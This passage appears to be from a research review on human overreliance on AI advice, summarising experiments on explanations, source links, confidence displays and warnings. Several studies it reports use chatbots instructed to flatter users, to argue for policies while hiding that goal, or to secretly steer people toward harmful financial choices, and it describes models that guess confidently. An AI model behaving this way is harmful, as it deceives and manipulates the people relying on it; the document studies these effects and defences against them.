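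The drop in the number of students who accepted everything doesn't fully account for the improvement either. The published averages imply that the other students accepted about 49% of the flawed suggestions without the requirement and about 30% with it. The requirement probably turned some careless students into selective ones, so these other students may differ between the groups, but that would tend to make the gap smaller. Tao and colleagues conclude that asking for reasoning is what helped, and that adding steps to an interface doesn't by itself make people think more. Their figures on flawed suggestions support this much better than their counts of students who accepted everything do.

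### Leaving part of the answer out

A designer can also make people think by giving them an incomplete answer, such as part of a route or an argument without its conclusion. Sander de Jong, Ville Paananen and colleagues tested incomplete explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 264 people looked for shortest paths, and in another, 210 people corrected text. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, people relied on wrong answers less when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, but least when they saw a complete solution.

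This casts some doubt on the idea that withholding information makes people think. If filling in the gaps made people think harder, the partial solutions should have worked better than the complete ones.

The most likely explanation is that a partial route takes more effort to check than a whole one. Someone who can see a whole route can add up its length and compare it with an alternative. Someone who sees only part of it must first work out the rest, and by then has done much of the task themselves. According to the effort account described earlier, people check only when the expected gain is greater than the effort. If a check gains two cents on average, it is worth making when the effort is equivalent to one cent, but not when it is equivalent to three.

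A complete solution might bring the effort below that limit for most people, and a partial one for only some, which would produce the order that de Jong and colleagues found. Explanations had no effect in many experiments, and Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly suggest that they may not have made checking easy enough.

In the food experiment, Buçinca and colleagues only delayed the explanation, whereas a partial explanation permanently withholds some of what people need to check the answer. This suggests leaving the answer incomplete in a different way, by giving the reasoning and omitting only the conclusion.

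*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested incomplete answers, among other designs, in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The control group saw the recommended answer with an explanation. Another group saw an "implicit answer", which was an argument that never stated which option it supported for the logic questions, and a calculation without its last step for the jars.

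When the advice was bad, people with the implicit answer stuck to their own answers significantly more often on both tasks. They also tended to ignore good advice more, though on the logic questions this difference could be due to chance. On the jars, it was significant when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance. The design did not significantly improve accuracy on either task, and people took significantly longer.

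Bo and colleagues also calculated how often people switched to advice that was better than their own answer, divided by how often they switched to advice that was not. A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. The implicit answer did not significantly raise this ratio on either task, so there is no clear evidence that it helped people tell good advice from bad.

Some participants may never have worked out what the AI was recommending. Bo and colleagues suggest that people skipped the last step of the jar calculation if they were happy with their own estimate or thought the reward was too small. The largest possible bonus for the whole experiment was 26 cents. People can't follow a recommendation they haven't worked out, so leaving the answer incomplete can reduce overreliance without making anyone think harder about whether the advice is right.

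People who control how much of the answer to reveal may also avoid thinking. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025), learners preferred hints that made the answer easier to find over hints that encouraged reflection. People behaved similarly with the button for AI advice, which they pressed for nearly every question. Still, several learners said the hints made them think, and the researchers found that the order of the hints and when learners asked for them mattered.

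A gap may be more useful when it is posed as a question. *AI Watchdog* cites earlier work in which people were more discerning when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. Unlike half of a route, a well-chosen question points people to something worth checking.

### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

Incomplete help may also leave more room for a writer's own words. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which a man waits to meet an old friend who turns out to be a policeman. Participants wrote an analysis of the man's decision to wait and retold the ending from the policeman's point of view. Each person had AI help with one task, either a fully written answer for the analysis or a five-point outline for the retelling.

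Two texts about the same story will overlap even if neither writer has seen the other's. Welzel and Vincent therefore also compared the unaided texts with the AI suggestion that those writers had not seen, and used the result as a baseline. They measured similarity in vocabulary, grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment. For vocabulary they used the Jaccard coefficient:

different words that appear in both texts ÷ different words that appear in either text

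Word overlap with the AI's answer rose from 0.104 without help to 0.128 with the fully written answer. If each text contained 100 different words, that would be an increase from about 19 shared words to 23. Structure and sentiment also moved significantly closer to the AI's answer, but meaning did not. With the outline, only sentiment moved significantly closer.

The experiment doesn't establish that outlines influence writers less than full answers do. Everyone who received an outline was retelling the story and everyone who received a full answer was analysing it, so the difference may come from the task. An outline also contains few words to borrow, so it can shape what someone writes about without much effect on the wording. More writers said they had used the outline (22) than the full answer (15), although about equal numbers saw each.

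The experiment measured adoption, not overreliance, because the researchers had checked the suggestions and meant them to be accurate. They missed one mistake in the full answer, which misquotes the story's line that twenty years cannot change a man's nose from a Roman to a pug. Counting the participants who repeated the misquotation would have given a small measure of whether people checked the suggestions, but Welzel and Vincent do not report that count.

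The study had 47 participants, enough to detect fairly large shifts in wording and to indicate which measures may be worth using again. The researchers tested several related outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and describe the results as exploratory. In the overall comparison, only the shift in sentiment would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for four tests.

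They then built an editor that shows writers how similar their text is to AI output they have consulted. Writers paste the AI's text into a side panel, and bars showing the similarity rise or fall as they type. Only four university students tried it, each writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice, and there was no comparison group. Even if all four had reacted the same way, fewer than half of students in general might do so.

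The four reacted differently. One tried to push the bars down, while another looked at them and decided "I could rely more on it". A third noticed a bar jump after pasting in some text. The display can draw attention to borrowing, but what people do next depends on what they want from the AI.

Similarity also does not reliably show whether someone has checked a suggestion, because a writer can lower the bars by paraphrasing. A student who put the fabricated theory into their own words would get a better score with the error still in the proposal.

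## Do explanations, sources and confidence levels help people check?

An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes a mistake easier to find. When it only makes the AI look competent, people accept more of the AI's suggestions, including the wrong ones. Source links and confidence levels can also either reduce or increase overreliance.

### Explanations that expose the mistake

In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, an explanation helped people check an AI's suggestions. The simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route to it highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

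On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighting did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance. Solving a large maze takes a long search, but with the highlighting people could quickly check whether the highlighted path crossed a wall. This saved little effort on small mazes.

Other participants got the route as written directions ("left, left, up"). They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighting, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In another version, the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong exits.

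All these explanations described the AI's route, but some took much more work to check. The mazes were a favourable case for checking because every wrong route contained a visible fault, but a language model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.

In an earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations that did less to expose mistakes. They noted that experiments in which explanations appeared to improve decisions had used an AI much more accurate than the participants. In one of them, people detected deceptive reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, which scored 87% by itself. When the AI is that much more accurate, people can improve just by agreeing with it more often.

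Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the phrases that most influenced the AI.

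On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation left them at 88%, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and mislead them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves.

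Highlighted phrases are not enough to tell whether a review is positive. If a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees the praise highlighted may stop before the complaint. Bansal and colleagues also highlighted the best evidence for the opposite verdict, but only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, but on LSAT questions they still had to find the right answer after suspecting a wrong one. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

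### Source links and contradictions

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and many now add links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations and links. They gave 308 people eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

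| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Without any support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Links without explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

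Links alone may not be the best choice for every AI. Adding an explanation to the links raised the adherence rate by 6.5 points and lowered the override rate by 8.7 points. By the team-accuracy formula, adding the explanation improves decisions if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, provided people behave the same way with a better AI. Most products should be at least that accurate, so a company that cares only about average accuracy has a reason to keep the explanation, even though people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

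Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who saw links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. On these figures, the cases with a click account for a little over half of the improvement over having no links. The rest may come from people growing suspicious of answers that lacked links, which 29 participants said had made them disagree with Theta.

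The 37% is low, considering that the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. People who opened a page that could have corrected them still gave the wrong answer almost two-thirds of the time. They may not have found the relevant passage, or may have read only enough to confirm that the page was about the right topic. People also chose whether to click, so clicking may not explain all of the advantage of those who did.

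Links make people more confident even if they don't open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust although they barely supported the claim. In a user study of commercial chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where people hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

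Readers can spot a contradiction within an explanation without clicking through to a source. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, even though simple arithmetic or a second reading would have refuted them, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so some of that difference may come from the questions themselves.

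### Showing the evidence in place

If people won't follow a link, an interface can put the relevant passage beside the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with sources when they could open the evidence in place, for example with a drop-down button.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with two others. In the study, 162 people checked details, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, one saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and one saw an explanation written by a language model.

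The published averages show how often people accepted answers and how often they judged them correctly. Together these imply the approximate rates below.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Caught wrong answers | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct judgments overall | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |

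Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but there was a large difference in checking. People with the AI explanation missed most of the errors but accepted nearly every right answer, which offset the misses. They also put more trust than the other groups in the AI that had extracted the facts, although all three groups had seen facts of the same quality.

Irons and colleagues gave participants a misleading reason to trust the explanations. They said a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had prompted the model to justify the answer, and it only sometimes objected to a wrong one. The experiment therefore shows the danger of presenting a justification as a check. A model asked to look for errors, or to argue both sides, might do better.

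The three paragraphs saved time without this drawback, but they did not suit every fact. A location usually appears in one sentence, but a list of threats to a species may draw on the whole article. When checking lists and summaries, people shown the paragraphs were somewhat less accurate than those shown the full text, though the difference was not significant. They also rejected more of these answers, perhaps because the evidence they needed was not on the screen.

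### When two parts of an AI agree

Some AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as photographs and written records, and give a single verdict. Showing what the system concluded from each kind of data might help people notice when the verdict is unreliable. In November 2026, Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars in German online listings were reasonably priced or overpriced.

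GPT-5.1 assessed every listing three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both.

People who saw only the combined verdict made the right decision 61.8% of the time, and people who saw everything did so 66.9% of the time. The adherence rate rose from 67.8% to 77.4% between these groups, while the override rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. If the adherence rate is on the horizontal axis of a graph and the override rate on the vertical, the line from the first group to the second has a slope of

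(35.4 − 43.8) ÷ (77.4 − 67.8) = −8.4 ÷ 9.6 ≈ −0.88

A slope of −1.00 would mean that people had simply become more willing to agree, since their acceptance rates for wrong and right suggestions would rise equally. A slope of −3.00 would leave accuracy unchanged, since one point of adherence counts as much as three points of overriding in the team-accuracy formula when the AI is right 75% of the time.

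The change of −0.88 was far from −3.00, and accuracy rose by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points. But the change was also close to −1.00, so people had barely improved at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted right advice 11.6 points more often than wrong advice with the combined verdict alone, and 12.8 points more often with everything on the screen. If the AI had been right for only 40% of the cars, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about a point.

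Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in catching errors. But accepting every verdict would have scored 75%, more than any group achieved, and the fuller displays helped by moving people closer to doing that.

When the verdicts from a car's photographs and specifications matched, showing them separately raised the adherence rate from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the override rate from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had hoped the conflict would prompt people to look harder.

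People seem to have treated matching verdicts as independent confirmation, but both came from one model, which could make the same mistake twice. The researchers had also selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts matched. In an ordinary system, a match might predict accuracy, and following it would then be reasonable. These participants couldn't tell whether it did, because they never learned which of their decisions were right.

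### What a stated 80% means

A confidence level is meant to show people which suggestions to check. This works only if the AI is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain are right, and the same holds at every other level.

One answer isn't enough to tell whether an 80% confidence level was justified. To test it, researchers collect many answers marked 80% and count how many are right. With 100 answers, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, so 76 correct answers would be consistent with 80% confidence, while 60 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Distinguishing 80% from 77% takes about a thousand answers. The test questions should resemble those that users ask, because a model may be well calibrated on trivia but overconfident about medicine.

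To be useful, confidence levels have to be calibrated and also separate likely mistakes from answers that are probably right. If an AI is right 80% of the time and marks every answer 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which answers most need checking.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the review classifier's confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. The raw scores were poorly calibrated, so the researchers adjusted them using reviews with known answers. They then split 50 beer reviews at the median confidence, about 89%. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above that level and 18 of the 25 below it. Someone who checked only the 25 lower-confidence reviews would have a chance to catch seven of the AI's eight mistakes. Rejecting all 25 of those answers would be a mistake, because most of them were right.

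All the participants who had AI help in that experiment saw its confidence, so we can't tell how much the confidence level contributed to their good results. A more recent experiment did include a group without it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw one of three displays:

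- a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer
- a diagram of its arguments, with an uncertainty score for each
- red shading on words to which the model had given a low probability

None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without confidence information and between 62% and 65% with it. Shading the words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Since accuracy did not rise, the extra agreement must have included wrong answers as well as right ones. One problem with such shading is that a word's probability measures how predictable the wording was. It can be low because a synonym was also likely, even when the model gives the fact itself a high probability.

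The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% among those without confidence information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without going elsewhere. But the scores came from the same model as the answer. The researchers adjusted them with a calibration method and did not choose responses for the quality of their scores. They note that models often remain overconfident when wrong. The experiment tested scores of the quality that models commonly produce, so better scores might have given a better result.

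Confidence displays have done better in other studies. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites one laboratory study in which showing uncertainty reduced overreliance and another in which highlighting by confidence helped people catch errors. It also cites work in which shading uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

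### Why "I'm not sure" changes behaviour

Interfaces can also express confidence in words. *U-Lens* (2026) argues that this is especially important for chatbots because people already use them through language. In an earlier experiment by Kim and others, summarised by Villavicencio and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective.

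One likely reason is that the first-person wording ties the doubt to this particular answer. Readers can take the impersonal version as a remark about the subject, as if experts disagreed about it. A phrase at the start of the answer is also hard to miss, whereas readers have to interpret a coloured bar or open a link.

Words are less precise than numbers, so two readers may take "I'm not sure" to mean quite different probabilities. Researchers can still test whether the phrase is informative by comparing the accuracy of answers with and without it. If the accuracy is the same, the phrase is only a general warning and doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

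### Models that guess

An interface that waits for the model to express doubt also depends on how often the model does so. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) measures this with a test of factual knowledge in more than 40 topics. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know." When the test appeared, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

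In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test, which leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models score lower on it because the questions changed, so comparisons between models need results from the same version.

The rate matters a great deal to someone who relies on the model to express doubt. Suppose a person asks two models the same 100 questions, and each model is unable to answer 20 of them correctly. A model with a rate of 60% would give wrong answers to 12 of those 20 and decline to answer the other 8, so about 13% of its 92 answers would be wrong. A model with a rate of 5% would give one wrong answer, or roughly 1% of its 81 answers. A user who has learned to check only when the model expresses doubt would miss 12 errors with the first model and one with the second. These missed errors resemble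 the omission errors in the flight simulator.

The test records whether a model answers, but not how confident it would say it is. A model that often guesses might still give its guesses low confidence scores, which a display could use. A company would have to check whether this is true of the exact model and settings it uses, and check again after every update.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own answer. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, a standard search method selected the paragraphs by matching words in the answer with words in the article. It returned the closest passages whether the answer was right or wrong, so readers had to judge the answer themselves.

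## Does warning people about the AI protect them?

Language models often guess without giving any sign of doubt, so many chatbots carry a fixed notice that they can make mistakes. Such a warning needs no change to the AI and takes a few seconds to read. But in experiments, some warnings cut the AI's influence by half or more, while others made no measurable difference.

Warnings vary in content and timing. The mildest say only that the user is talking to an AI. Others say that the AI can be wrong, that it favours one side, or that it flatters its users. Disclosure of intent goes further and tells people what someone has instructed the AI to make them think or do. Warnings can appear before the task, in a banner that stays on the screen, beside a suspicious message, or in a debriefing afterwards.

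### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments about an invented disease. Participants played clinicians and judged 60 images of tissue, each a mixture of dark and light cells. The majority colour showed whether the patient was ill or healthy. A simulated AI put its verdict above each image. It was wrong on ten of the 60, all images in which one particular colour led by 60% to 40%. Participants then judged 25 more images without the AI.

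The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of presenting the AI's accuracy figure with leaving it out. In the second, with 198 people online, half read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but worked without the AI's help. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

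| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

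The general warning cut errors by more than 40% in the second experiment, but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Across both experiments, warned participants misjudged about 24% of these images and unwarned participants about 32%. The standard error of that gap is about four points, so the warning probably helps, but less than the second experiment alone suggests. The warning did not make people reject good advice, since warned and unwarned participants made about equally few mistakes on the images that the AI judged correctly.

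Vicente and Matute draw two further conclusions that their data support only weakly. They recommend stating how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right, but the two groups who read those figures did not differ significantly. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning stopped people from repeating the AI's mistakes once it was off. At that point, unwarned participants differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

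People who worked without the AI misjudged only 4% of these images, so a warned participant could almost always have found the right answer by looking at the picture. Knowing how often the AI failed was not enough to make people look. In the first experiment, students who had read no accuracy figure estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, when the true figure was 17%. They had noticed its errors, yet they made more mistakes by following it than either of the other groups.

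### Warnings about bias

Warnings did not protect people who used an AI to write about political and social questions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote with an autocomplete assistant that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

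Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Neither a warning before writing nor a debriefing afterwards reduced the shift. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team because both methods had protected people against misinformation in earlier research.

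According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the researchers' explanation is that people in effect write the biased view themselves, which can change what they think. The suggestions moved attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, which supports this explanation. But Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text, so writing the words can't be the whole explanation. Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions can also set the topics writers think about. A warning about bias doesn't bring to mind the topics that the suggestions leave out.

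Another kind of warning did change how much text people took from a writing assistant. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short texts about subjects such as their favourite food or holiday. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's "values". The researchers made the chart by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, at least ten times each.

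Seeing the chart reduced the share of the final text that came from the AI by 20% on average. Only the version that didn't compare the AI's values with the writer's own led people to write more distinctive texts, although Gao and colleagues had expected the comparison to make the chart work better.

Most of the suggestions in this experiment were neutral towards the values on the chart, so people seem to have used the assistant less in general, rather than avoiding only the suggestions that reflected its values. This result is compatible with the failed warnings about biased autocomplete, because this team measured use of the assistant while the other measured opinions, and a writer's opinion can change even if they take fewer words from an assistant.

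### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Participants saw one of three banners above the chat, or none:

- a statement that the chatbot was an AI, not a human
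- a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

Telling people the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, find it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But they did not make people significantly more willing to apologise or make amends, or significantly less sure that they had been in the right.

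This contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Each warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they had been in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are similar in size, though only the one on objectivity is statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, but for people's belief that they were right, the data are compatible with improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The experiment therefore shows that any protection was small, but doesn't rule it out.

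The effect may have been so small partly because people felt just as understood and validated with the warnings as without them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work partly through this feeling, and cite research in which flattery from other people influenced behaviour even when the recipients knew it was insincere. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users but doubt that it is flattering them.

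### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared this kind of label with a disclosure of intent. In the study, 1,500 UK adults each gave their view of one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then gave their view again. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

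A control group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the chat and a banner during it that marked the content as AI-generated. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the instructions. The AI label added no new information, since 98 or 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to a chatbot. In the control group, 29.5% remembered seeing a label, although they had not been shown one.

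People could also have guessed that a campaign's chatbot would argue for the campaign's policy, but reading the instructions still halved the shift. Perhaps they hadn't guessed, or perhaps learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal made them wary. The card disclosed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People who read the card found the conversation more manipulative and said they had argued against it more, but they were not significantly angrier.

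People whose views shifted less didn't necessarily judge better. The policies had no right answers, and some people may have resisted sound arguments once they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A health agency that disclosed the aims of an honest chatbot might lose influence in the same way.

A campaign that discloses its instructions might also lose goodwill. People who read the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so campaigns have a reason not to disclose them voluntarily. A campaign could also misreport its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

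### Marking manipulation as it happens

Some researchers have built interfaces that point out manipulation during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested one called DISARM with 488 people who wanted advice on a subject such as managing their money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to secretly steer people towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions.

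After the third reply, people with DISARM saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. Some of that difference may be because people who had read that the chatbot was manipulative were reluctant to report that it had swayed them. They challenged its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, disputed its claims in 28.4%, and carried on without resistance in 40.5%.

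The chatbot chose its manipulation tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice, so DISARM did not have to detect the manipulation. A real manipulator would hide its tactic. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. A language model's labels agreed with those of two researchers barely more than by chance, and the two researchers agreed only moderately with each other.

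Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so distrusting it was always the right response. People with DISARM might have become just as suspicious of an honest chatbot.

*AI Watchdog* tested a tool that looks for manipulation using only the text of the chat. A separate language model reads each exchange, and an animated dog beside the chat barks when the model flags possible manipulation. In the experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or describing one hotel much more warmly than another. Some participants read a briefing on these tactics beforehand, while others received prompts during the chat.

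| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Prompts during the chat, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Prompts during the chat, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the group with dismissible prompts differed significantly from the group without help. The benefit was clearest in the hotel choice, where the chatbot favoured a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissible prompts. In the other choices, following the chatbot was not always a mistake, since a suggestion that comes with a compliment can still be good.

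The researchers had predicted that prompts requiring a reply would work best. These prompts may have worked less well than dismissible ones, but the difference could be due to chance. People could type anything to continue, and each person received about 13 alerts, roughly four of them when the researchers had planned no manipulation. Students in Tao and colleagues' experiment did catch more flaws when they had to write reasons, but they were writing about suggestions they had to accept or reject anyway.

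Participants could also flag messages that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the planned ones. The dismissible prompts improved people's choices without making them flag more messages. The warnings about flattery, by contrast, changed what people thought of the chatbot but had little or no effect on their intentions. Asking people whether they noticed manipulation is therefore a poor way to judge whether a warning protected them.

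### What separates the warnings that worked

The table shows how much each warning reduced the AI's influence compared with no warning. The experiments measured influence differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | What people learned | When | Subject | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute | The AI is wrong 20% of the time | Before | Facts | 55% |
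| Vicente and Matute | AI can err and be biased | Before | Facts | 42%, then 9% in the repeat |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant may be biased | Before or after | Opinions | None found |
| Gao and colleagues | The AI has certain values | Before | Personal writing | 20% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may flatter you | Throughout | Personal conflicts | None established |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | You are talking to an AI | Before and throughout | Opinions | None |
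| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's instructions | Before, with a banner throughout | Opinions | 50% |
| Smith and colleagues | Its tactics and hidden aims | During | Advice | 78% |
| *AI Watchdog* | A message may be manipulative (dismissible prompt) | During | Choices | 25% |

Warnings have had mixed results with both facts and opinions, so the difference between the two does not explain the conflict. Warnings about factual errors clearly helped in one experiment but hardly helped when it was repeated. Disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved one shift in opinion, but warnings about biased autocomplete had no effect on another.

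Specific warnings have better support, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned people to a bare AI label or a full disclosure. But the warning about flattery also described exactly what the chatbot was doing, and it changed little. *AI Watchdog* cites a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels on products revealed a commercial motive but did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

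Another advantage of the disclosed instructions over the flattery warning was that people who read them knew for certain what the chatbot would argue for, and so in which direction to correct. A person who reads that a chatbot *may* agree with them when they are wrong still has to work out whether they are wrong this time.

The effect of timing is harder to judge. DISARM, which intervened during the conversation, had the strongest result, but it also disclosed far more than most warnings. *AI Watchdog* directly compared briefings before the chat with prompts during it and found no significant difference. The flattery warning stayed on screen throughout and still had little effect. The only warning tested here that came solely afterwards was the debriefing about biased autocomplete, which people received once they had written their texts, and it failed.

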